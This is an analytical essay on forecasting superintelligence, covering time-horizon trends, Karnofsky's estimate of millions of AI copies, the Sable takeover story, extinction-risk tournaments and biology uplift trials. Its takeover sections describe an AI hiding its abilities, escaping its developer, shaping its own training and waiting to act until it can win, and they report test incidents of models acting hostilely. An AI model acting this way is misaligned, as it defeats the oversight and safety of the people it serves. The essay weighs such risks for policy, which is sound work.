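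Expert surveys also distinguish between machines being able to do all work and actually doing it. Sarma and colleagues cite one in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. That 69-year gap seems far too long if machines are better and cheaper at everything, and the surveyed researchers' answers also shifted by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question was worded.

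In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timetable, arguing that people were already adopting AI much faster than their theory suggests. Todd's figures partly support this. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4% most forecasters expected but still a small part of the economy.

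Epoch AI's experience with its own work suggests why adoption might come in jumps. An AI that meets 65% of a task's requirements saves little work, because a person has to find and fix every mistake. AI improved for years without affecting one simple chart-making task, but the change was quick once it came. Hong and colleagues dropped the task from their test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

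The wider economy's delay in adopting AI may matter less for the dangers of superintelligence than either side's figures suggest. In "AI 2027", the decisive work happens inside the company that builds the AI. That company has no old factory to redesign, and it can use a new model before anyone else. Hospitals and law courts could take decades to adopt AI while its developer adopted it in weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for what happens afterwards, because an AI would depend on slow-changing institutions to use factories, laboratories or power stations.

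### Beyond the human scale

METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, so it can only use tasks that people can do. Kwa and colleagues note that a future system could have an infinite time horizon, which would mean only that no task was too long for it. They also warn that their forecast of a one-month horizon covers software, not all mental work. Extending the curve indefinitely leads only to an AI that can finish any long project a competent professional could finish, whereas a superintelligence has to be much better than the best people at almost everything.

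Completing more easy tasks doesn't close this gap. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. By the same reasoning, a model with a time horizon of one working year might be no more original than a good contractor who worked for a year.

The evidence that AI does not stop at the human level is stronger in fields where results can be checked without a human judge. Chess programs can play each other when no human is strong enough to test them. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician could find, and AI has now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In these fields, developers can keep training and measuring AI after it surpasses the best people. Where only a human expert can judge the result, as with METR's research designs, a model has less to learn from once it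 is as good as the judge. Whether the measured curves can be extended to superintelligence therefore depends on how much of the world's important work has results that can be checked, and on how well skills learned there carry over to the rest.

Sarma and colleagues are cautious about the whole field. Nobody can say how accurate forecasts of human-level AI are, because none has yet come due. Todd's scoring only partly fills this gap, since it covers short periods and mostly benchmark scores. People with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as military planners use scenarios, to prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on their probability. They also want governments to name in advance the observations that would change their plans, such as an AI completing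 a software project of several weeks on its own. A two-week project is one doubling away from a horizon of 40 hours, or about four months on the faster trend and seven on the slower.

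## Takeover scenarios built only from known technologies

An AI that could finish a year-long software project would not necessarily be able to defeat humanity, and no capability curve shows how it might. People who fear superintelligence have written takeover scenarios to explain how, and two of the best known are meant to work without exotic inventions. Holden Karnofsky estimates how many AI workers of ordinary human ability one company could run. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from its developer.

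### Counting the copies

In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky assumes that people, for some reason, keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reason to later essays and asks only whether the AIs would succeed. Each AI can do what a skilled person could do while working remotely from a computer, and none is superintelligent.

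The danger comes from their number. Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has enough hardware to run a great many copies. If training takes C arithmetic operations and each copy uses r operations a second, the same amount of computing provides

N = C/(r × 31.5 million)

years of work, because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. Karnofsky uses C = 10^30 and r = 10^14, adapted from a forecast in which such AI arrives around 2036. N is then about 320 million. If training took a year, the same machines could next run more than 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money to rent more machines.

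Numbers alone would not be enough for AIs to take over. India and China each have more than a billion people, as well as armies and factories, and neither can conquer everyone else. The AIs would have the advantage that people had already put them to work inside companies, and perhaps armies, all over the world. Karnofsky expects them to behave well for a long time and then act together, as rebels do when they see a real chance of winning. They would still need human allies and computers to run on that nobody could switch off. He admits that people's ability to unplug servers would make a takeover harder, but thinks so many AIs would probably find a way round it.

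A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could defeat the rest. Karnofsky answers that this would not protect people if the AIs sided with each other against them. The outcome therefore depends more on whether the AIs would cooperate with each other than on how many there are. If half of them stayed loyal to their owners, people would have 160 million expert defenders. titotal's hope that a controllable AI could defeat a rogue one also depends on whether the AIs would cooperate with each other.

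Karnofsky thinks limiting the number of AIs would not remove the danger either, because it would leave a lot of computing power that one escaped system could use to copy itself. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

### What real hardware could run

In 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made a similar estimate for a real company, finding that OpenAI had enough hardware to run its models at about 10^25 operations a day. At that rate, the 10^30 operations in Karnofsky's example would take about 270 years, so his scenario needs far more hardware than OpenAI had then. With his figure for r, OpenAI could have run about 1.2 million copies around the clock.

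Epoch AI preferred to count tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000, which would make the models equal to 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a day's human work on METR's tasks, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do.

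Costs have fallen quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped 13-fold a year since 2023. If the whole drop came from using less computing, the hardware for 7 million workers could run about 90 million a year later. Companies have also bought many more chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI concluded that the current expansion could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, which means more than 160 million. A population as large as Karnofsky's is therefore no longer far-fetched. But it would consist of agents that still fail at many ordinary jobs, and many different companies would own them.

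José Luis Ricón argues in *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), on his blog Nintil, that Karnofsky's calculation ignores memory. He estimates that the 1,024 chips that trained GPT-3 were fast enough to run about 125,000 copies of it but could store only about 90. The second figure is too pessimistic, because a server can store a model once and use it for many conversations at the same time, with some extra memory for each. But memory does impose a limit that Karnofsky left out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page describes an index from November 2026 that compares chips by memory and communication as well as speed.

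### The story of Sable

In the book, a company called Galvanic trains Sable and runs it for sixteen hours on a list of hard mathematics problems. Sable runs on 200,000 chips, remembers what it learns and thinks mostly in lists of numbers instead of words. During the night its way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's safeguards no longer detect the warning signs. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. AI in Context quotes the main passages in its notes on how its 40-minute video of the story differs from the book.

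Sable then influences its own further training, escapes, and builds specialised versions of itself, including one for biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves and leaves people more dependent on AI. By the last chapter Sable has become a superintelligence with technology close to the limits of physics, and humanity is finished.

Yudkowsky and Soares made choices that they thought would make the story harder for Sable. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that readers might otherwise think the AI had won only because its developer was reckless. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* calls Sable's spread through the world "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Yudkowsky and Soares could instead have had Galvanic simply order Sable to improve itself, and gone straight from the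 opening to the last chapter.

The evidence that each element is possible varies in strength. The early chapters mostly extend current practice. AI companies already train on huge numbers of chips and make smaller models that imitate their best ones, and research in late 2024 suggested that models could do more when they reasoned in numbers rather than words. Pandemics already happen. For the last chapter, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* lists molecular machines, computers the size of stars and oceans used as coolant, with links to work on each. It calls these exact technologies speculative and claims only that some technology near the physical limits is likely. The case for very small machines rests on living things such as algae, which are solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day.

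Sable's most important unproven ability, which the book assumes it has on the first night, is combining the work of its 200,000 chips almost perfectly. Each chip produces 100 lists of numbers a second, so together they produce just over a trillion in sixteen hours. If each list were worth one word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think that many. On the same assumption, a single chip would work at only 30 times human speed and do about a month of human thinking in the sixteen hours. The fourteen thousand years are the sum of 200,000 separate months, and they amount to one long train of thought only if Sable has this ability.

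Large groups do not usually work that well. A July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page argues that even millions of AI researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. AI in Context dropped this ability from its video, where Sable is many separate copies that reason in words, like today's models. The video's makers think more capable versions of existing AI might be dangerous enough without it.

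### When a story sets a lower bound

Yudkowsky and Soares use their story as a lower bound. If Sable could win by these means, a smarter AI could win by the same means or find better ones. They say in the *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the story "isn't a prediction".

Like Epoch AI's argument about a billion expert AIs, this argument assumes that the smarter system has the same opportunities as the less capable one. It might have fewer, because the company that built it and governments might guard it more closely if they knew how capable it was.

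The larger difficulty is that the argument depends on Sable's plan working. Tsiolkovsky could calculate a rocket's speed from its fuel, whereas the story's result depends on how millions of people respond. Nobody has defeated humanity by any method, so there is no successful example for a smarter agent to improve on. The plan also needs people who will help, time for experiments, and eventually factories that work without human labour, none of which intelligence alone supplies. Anyone who accepts the whole story for Sable should accept it for a more capable AI with the same access. But readers who think Sable would fail at the factories have no reason to change their minds until they learn how the smarter AI would build them.

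### What AI had shown by December 2026

The table sorts the main ingredients of the two scenarios. "In use" means AI has done the thing with real results, and "in tests" means it has done so only in experiments, simulations or evaluations.

| Ingredient | Status | Evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Enough hardware for millions of AI workers | In use | OpenAI's models were producing trillions of tokens a day in 2025 |
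| Original research in mathematics and codebreaking | In use | Solutions to long-open problems, and weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on |
| Software projects of about a working week | In tests | Success about half the time |
| Persuading strangers | In tests | Better than elite debaters, but not at getting people to do serious harm |
| Running a business | In tests | Most models went bankrupt in simulation |
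| Trying to influence its own training | In tests | Claude in 2024, in a much cruder form than Sable |
| Attacking outsiders without instructions to do so | In tests | Some of the targets were real |
| One mind spread over 200,000 chips | Not shown | Today's systems run as separate copies |
| Lasting independence from human control | Not shown | No known AI has kept its own money, hardware and allies |
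| Secret cooperation among millions of copies | Not shown | Karnofsky assumes it |
| Causing a pandemic | Not shown | Tests of AI's help with biology measure much smaller steps |
| Factories that run and copy themselves without people | Not shown | Existing factories depend on human suppliers and repairers |

Tests of AI models are now less clearly separated from the real world. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a model had acted against a real software project during testing in July. According to Epoch AI, agents in another group's evaluation tried to find security flaws in its website and impersonated staff in October, but they reached no private data. These incidents show that some models will take hostile actions nobody wanted. Neither incident came close to lasting independence, since people discovered and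 investigated both.

Nearly all the takeover capabilities already in use are digital. Most of those still missing involve staying hidden, cooperating on a huge scale or controlling physical things. Progress on the digital capabilities could be a poor guide to progress on the missing ones, which are also harder to test because no responsible laboratory would run a real takeover attempt.

### Many steps and many routes

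Every added detail makes a story less probable. If a takeover needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole plan has about an 11% chance of succeeding (0.8^10). A detailed story can still feel more likely than a vague one, so readers may come away too worried.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that every detail is an opportunity for their story to be wrong. They write that real events would be stranger, and call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". But they argue that many other stories end the same way. AI might advance through a breakthrough in memory, or stall for years before someone finds a better method. It might also spread gradually through the economy until, one ordinary day, the systems could push people aside if they worked together. A commenter in *For FAI*, a 2013 LessWrong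 discussion, makes the same argument about weapons and tools, saying that molecular nanotechnology is only one of a dozen things an AI could use, so at least one would probably work.

This reply can rescue the argument, but only if the routes fail for different reasons. Suppose there are k independent routes, each with a chance q of success, and all of them require some shared condition that has a chance s. The chance that at least one succeeds is

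P = s × [1 − (1 − q)^k]

With twelve routes at 10% each, the part in square brackets is 72%, and so is P if the shared condition is certain. If the condition's chance is 20%, P falls to about 14%, and even a thousand routes could not raise it above 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares's three openings all assume that the AI wants something people don't, that nobody stops it in time, and that it can eventually do without human workers. Ruling out one route leaves the other eleven, so critics should concentrate on these shared conditions.

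Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. They say such stories usually make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. But a writer controls both sides of a story and can let either win. Ricón's suggestion of war games is better because a separate team can play the defenders and respond in ways the writer would not have chosen.

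### Experiments, factories and human help

Ricón asks how much danger remains if the technological pessimists are right about everything: no advanced nanotechnology, no great scientific discoveries, no runaway self-improvement, and no power of persuasion beyond that of the best human con artist. He imagines a company the size of Google whose employees think a hundred times faster, remember everything and share thoughts directly. He thinks such a company could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

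A takeover using only known technologies would take time. Without nanotechnology, Ricón argues, the AI must either persuade people to cooperate or manufacture many general-purpose robots. He doubts that anyone can develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. The most capable AI models also need large data centres, which their owners could defend better than ordinary people can defend home computers. These limits would give people more chances to notice a takeover attempt, and he thinks governments should directly strengthen biosecurity, computer security and cooperation between data centre owners.

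In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results, but they think an AI could replace many experiments with thought. It could get more from old data, run many tests together, or build something that works whichever theory is true.

Their examples support a weaker conclusion than they draw. Einstein could check general relativity against Mercury's orbit without waiting for new measurements because astronomers already had good ones. An engineer designing an unfamiliar factory may have no such data. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because its scientists kept improving their methods, but it still took thirteen years. However, most of the mapping happened in the last two years, which suggests that better methods can shorten physical work a great deal. Nobody knows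 how much an AI could shorten the work a takeover would need.

How fast factories can copy themselves matters just as much. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, another LessWrong post, argues that self-copying robotic factories would be enough to replace human industry, even if nanotechnology is impossible. It cites an estimate that their number could double every five weeks. At that rate, twenty doublings would turn one factory into about a million in less than two years. But a commenter guesses that an ordinary machine shop would need about five years to make its own equipment, excluding electronics and other specialised parts. The same growth would then take a century, which would give governments time to change policy several times, whereas two years might be too short for them to respond.

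### Whether anything could refute "it would find a way"

If an AI is superintelligent by definition, anyone defending a takeover scenario can answer any obstacle by saying that the AI would find a way round it. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The charge of unfalsifiability is fair when "it would find a way" is used in place of an argument. Stockfish is superhuman at chess, but it still loses if its handicap is large enough.

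Ricón also objects that if an AI will always find a way, there is no point in studying how it might attack or how to stop it. He accepts that software can contain surprises nobody imagined, because its behaviour follows exact rules that a program can search. He sees much less room for surprise in physics, which people know fairly well, or in society, where small causes have effects too noisy to plan. His example of an implausible plan is an AI starting a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy.

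Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous AI to behave well until it can win, so years of good behaviour would not reassure them. A low test score might not either, because Sable, the AI in their scenario, hides its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their claim about intentions is therefore very hard to test from outside. Claims about abilities are easier to test, because developers can reward a model for doing its best and compare it with models that have no reason to hold back.

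Several results would count against the takeover scenarios. New generations of models might stop doing better against the same defences in realistic exercises on sealed networks. Teams of a million agents might achieve little more than teams of a thousand, which would undermine both Karnofsky's count and Sable's first night. Laboratory work and factory construction might still take almost as long as before, even after AI had planned them for years. The opposite results would strengthen the case for the scenarios. So would a robotic factory that made most of its own parts, which would be especially important because it would remove much of the need for human help.

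### Why nanotechnology is no longer the main example

In 2022 Yudkowsky's usual example of how an AI could kill everyone was nanotechnology. He called it a lower bound, in a passage that Ricón quotes, because Drexler and others had analysed in detail what such machines could do. The 2025 book leaves it out of the takeover itself. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose a scenario without general-purpose, atom-by-atom manufacturing because a superintelligence would not need such a large advantage.

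The change makes the argument easier to accept. Readers no longer have to settle whether Drexler's factories are feasible before considering the danger from AI. Ricón thinks that most people, if they had to choose, would dismiss the danger rather than read *Nanosystems*. The evidence on nanotechnology may also have contributed to the change. One commenter on the post about Drexler had followed the research since the 1990s and says that work on building with diamond-like materials struggled for years and then faded out. The commenter was glad to see the book drop nanotechnology as its main threat.

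Yudkowsky and Soares still think the most likely result of building a superintelligence is that it invents something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses". They now present this as a prediction and no longer use it as a premise of their argument.

The scenario is also slower if it doesn't assume microscopic machines. Such machines might leave people no time to react, whereas a robotic economy needs mines, power stations and transport that anyone can see. The commenter thinks people might then get two or three chances to correct an AI that was only slightly smarter than they are. But they might not use those chances, because an AI that needed human help to build its factories would have good reason to seem friendly until the factories were finished.

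## Extinction forecasts and capability thresholds: turning extrapolation into rules

A takeover scenario can show legislators what might go wrong, but a law also needs a reason that its opponents can examine and a rule for when it applies. Some people would justify a law with an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Others prefer a capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability, measured by tests, that triggers stronger safeguards a developer or government has committed to in advance.

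### The persuasion tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. They explained their reasoning to one another and could win prizes for good arguments. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived, and a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI below. The expert forecasts come only from the 30 or so experts who specialised in AI.

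| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The two groups disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do, and less about whether anyone would build it. In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much as if it had. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold gap remained. Doubters argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. More worried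 participants replied that there are many possible methods and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

Even the lower figure, a 0.38% chance of extinction, amounts to some 30 million expected deaths in a population of about eight billion, compared with 240 million for a 3% chance. Both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the threats. For decisions about cheap precautions, then, which figure we use matters less than whether we can trust either of them.

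Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer. Those who did this best were less worried than average. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though the latter group had only five members. Superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because many of them already knew one another's views.

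Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

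Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* raised two further doubts. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The wording of the question may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in 10,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such numbers.

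### What the first results could settle

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, as most forecasters have. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

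This is not a strong reason to trust the experts about extinction too, because they also expected more progress than the superforecasters in green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no link between a person's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Extending the current trend gave better predictions than the typical individual forecaster did. That supports using trends to predict AI capabilities a few years ahead, but the method can't be used to forecast AI-caused extinction because there is no past trend to extend.

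A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ties the estimate to AI's observable capabilities in 2030. Experts answered it in May and June 2026. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2%. If it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then, the estimate is 10%. As before, a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, not extinction. A government could revise its plans as it learned which condition held, although both percentages would still be opinions.

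### Numbers that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such figures at all. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. Car insurers use records of earlier accidents, and their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which records they choose. People have tried to estimate the chance of extinction from AI using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

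A forecaster could instead rely on a theory. Astronomers have no example of an asteroid causing human extinction, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate how the frequency falls as the energy rises. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global disaster. AI has no such theory, because its dangers depend on future inventions and on how governments respond.

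That leaves the forecaster's own track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two people who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that showing this person is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which Metaculus prefers, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

Their calculation assumes that the two people answer different questions, which makes them much harder to compare. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. A contest on rare events could therefore show who overestimates their probability. But a good record on floods and bank failures would still be weak evidence of accuracy about AI, so the lack of a reference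 class is the stronger objection.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* proposes judging a probability by whether observations can correct it. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before age six. Anyone could check his figure against the next year's records. But if someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 30%, nothing short of extinction would clearly show whether the estimate was too high or too low.

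A believer in probability might answer that evidence will gradually bring people together. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real / chance of the evidence if it is not)

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 post, argues that the ratio in brackets usually stays close to 1. For example, another year without disaster is almost as likely if AI will eventually kill everyone as if it never will. Some events even move people's estimates in opposite directions. When a model finds many security flaws, one observer may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, while another sees a warning that will lead governments to act.

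This describes the tournament well, but it doesn't apply to every kind of evidence. For example, researchers can test whether a particular training method produces deceptive behaviour, and people with different worldviews can agree in advance on what each result would mean. The Cosmos Institute recommends such research for the same reason it rejects extinction probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political objection, that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the companies and users who lose out. Citing experts who put the risk of extinction at 10% is not enough if those experts cannot explain how they reached that figure.

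A reader answered that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which is itself a claim about a risk they think nobody can estimate. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, but that principle is about who must give reasons and is not evidence that the danger is small.

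### Why forecasters still want a number

People who run forecasting contests reply that everyone already relies on such estimates. A critic who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but readers interpret that word differently. Numbers also help with events that have few precedents. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the estimated chance on Metaculus of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides.

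Wars have happened many times, so this success does little to show that anyone can forecast extinction. A better argument is that numbers expose inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out the United States for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These estimates cannot all be right, because they imply that the chance of a blackout followed by extinction is 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their estimate for extinction overall.

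The exercise also identifies an event, the blackout, that would change the person's mind. A legislator could use that information without believing any of the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this, since they see a role for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

### One probability, two states of knowledge

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests asking experts for more than a probability. The brief comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Its main example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

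How likely is the next roll to show a star? The answer depends on what the question means:

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. Only one of the six sides definitely has one, so belief is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so plausibility is 4/6.
- A reasonable probability, judging from the three visible sides, is 1/3.

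In general, an expert can divide their view of a catastrophe into three parts that add up to 1, written [C, N, I]. C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. Then

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C/(C + N)

The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Now take two experts who both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%.

| | First expert: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | Second expert: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
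|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Plausibility | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Probability | 0.25/1 = 0.25 | 0.001/0.004 = 0.25 |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and puts the odds at three to one against catastrophe. More research would not change this view, so a legislator who trusts the expert only has to decide how much to pay to reduce a one-in-four risk. The second expert knows almost nothing either way, so a small discovery that raised C from 0.001 to 0.002 would raise this expert's probability of catastrophe from 25% to 40%. A legislator who hears from the second expert has a strong reason to fund research, but a much weaker reason to pass a law that would be hard to reverse.

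The method can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.001 and a concerned group put it 250 times higher, at 0.25. The sceptics' beliefs could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then find the evidence for catastrophe equally weak and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they do not know.

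Combining several experts' estimates is less satisfactory. Suppose one expert assigns 15% belief to catastrophe and another assigns 20%, from independent evidence. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, a standard rule gives about 4%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied answers, and that these numbers are still attempts to quantify something unknowable.

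Another weakness of plausibility as a guide to policy is that someone who knows nothing about a danger must give it a plausibility of 1, whether the danger is AI or an alien invasion. A government that acted on high plausibility alone would have to guard against every danger it knew nothing about. Lohn's extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against, are more useful for deciding what to investigate next.

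### A threshold that present models can cross

Developers can set a capability threshold without estimating how likely extinction is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer names a dangerous ability and promises specific measures if a model turns out to have it. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. The measures take effect when a test finds the ability, and critics can examine the result because the model already exists.

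Biological weapons are the usual example. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against misuse and theft. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but could no longer rule it out.

In Lohn's terms, Anthropic acted on plausibility. Under a rule that required proof of danger, it would have had to wait for belief to rise. This difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are when a model has shown extensive knowledge of biology but nobody has watched a beginner use it in a laboratory.

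### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran that experiment. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

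The tasks used a harmless virus and represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). METR (2026) notes that the result surprised many experts.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis chosen after seeing the low completion rates, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

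The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect, since it would probably have detected a tenfold increase in those odds.

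How people used the models helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. People who used AI more did not do better at the cell task.

AI made much more difference on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with AI also outperformed experts without it on three of four tests. Models would therefore have crossed a danger threshold based on written tests well before one based on laboratory work.

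### How long a negative result lasts

If beginners build something dangerous with today's model, the lower-bound argument applies again: a more capable model with the same safeguards should help them at least as much. That result can justify a rule that continues to apply. If they fail, the test needs repeating, because they might succeed with a later model.

The laboratory trial shows how quickly this happens. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and the researchers published their results six months after it ended. They warn that newer tools specialised for biology make fewer of the errors that held people back, and that users are getting better at asking AI for help. METR's time horizons have grown greatly since 2025, but they mostly measure software work and cannot be converted into success rates for growing cells.

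The trial also left out steps that a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. On the other hand, all the participants were beginners. AI might help people with training more, because they could recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions. The developers' filters for dangerous requests were switched off, so the trial tested the models' abilities and not the safeguards.

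Those safeguards need their own tests. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to weapons, despite the safeguards in place. A company can notice that a model has crossed its threshold, add the safeguards it promised, and still fail to stop a determined user.

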